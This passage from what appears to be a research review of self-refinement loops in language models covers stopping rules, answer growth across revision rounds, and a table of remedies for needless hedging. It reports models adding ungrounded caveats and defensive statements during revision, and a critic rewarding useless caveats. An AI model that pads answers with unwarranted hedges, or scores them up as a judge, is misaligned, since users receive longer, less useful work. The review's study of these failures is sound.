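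Returning the first draft scored 0.700, compared with 0.670 after six rounds of revision, and used 86% fewer tokens, though the difference in score could be chance. Always choosing the best round would have scored 0.785, but none of the practical stopping rules could identify that round. Asking a judge to score every round more than doubled the number of tokens used. The questions were short, and a model could often answer them in one draft, so longer texts might benefit more from revision.

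One example shows why stopping the loop when the meaning is stable is a poor way to limit length. Over four rounds, an answer about whether two plant names are genera grew from 16 words to 82, 110 and then 162. The last step made it 47% longer but changed the measured meaning so little that the loop stopped, with the answer ten times its original length.

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) treats stopping as a decision about costs. After each round, the loop scores the text against a set of constraints. In simplified form, if *S*ₜ is the current score and *c* the cost of another round, it continues only when

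$$\mathbb{E}[S_{t+1} - S_t] > c$$

This rule works only as well as the score. The critic in the earlier scoring example awarded 12 points per round for useless caveats, so with that critic the rule would allow another round as long as the penalty for a round was below 12 points.

### Comparing the remedies

No experiment compares all these remedies on the same texts. The review chains that made GPT-6-astra hedge would be a good place to start, since a researcher could add a filter, a vote or the full paper separately and count the warranted caveats that survive. For now, the evidence comes from different tasks and models:

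| Remedy | Effect on hedging | Effect on length | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only for polishing | Almost none added in three rounds | Slightly shorter paragraphs | Overstated claims remain |
| Ask for claims as strong as the evidence warrants | Half as many ungrounded qualifications from GPT-6-astra, no reduction from GPT-5.5 | Not reported | The model may lack the evidence it needs |
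| Ignore doubts that are not in the draft | Defensive statements fell from 59 to 1 | Not tested, since all reports had a target of 500 words | Real gaps go unmentioned |
| Filter objections before writing | Defensive statements fell from 59 to 2 | Not tested, for the same reason | Errors that readers would miss may get through |
| Let the old text win a vote | Not tested | Less growth with Sonnet 4, unreliable with Sonnet 4.6 | Many model calls, and a text shaped by the judges' taste |
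| Set a word limit | Not tested | Often exceeded, even with a vote | Useful caveats may be cut to save space |
| Ask for minimal edits | Not tested | Usually limits growth, but Haiku 3.5 cut too much | Large faults may remain |
| Supply outside facts | Not tested | Stable with or without a check in one small test | Someone has to find reliable facts |
| Revise only when a check fails | Not tested | Not tested | Faults that no check covers remain |
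| Stop when changes become small | Not tested | One answer still grew tenfold | Needless caveats from the first revision stay |
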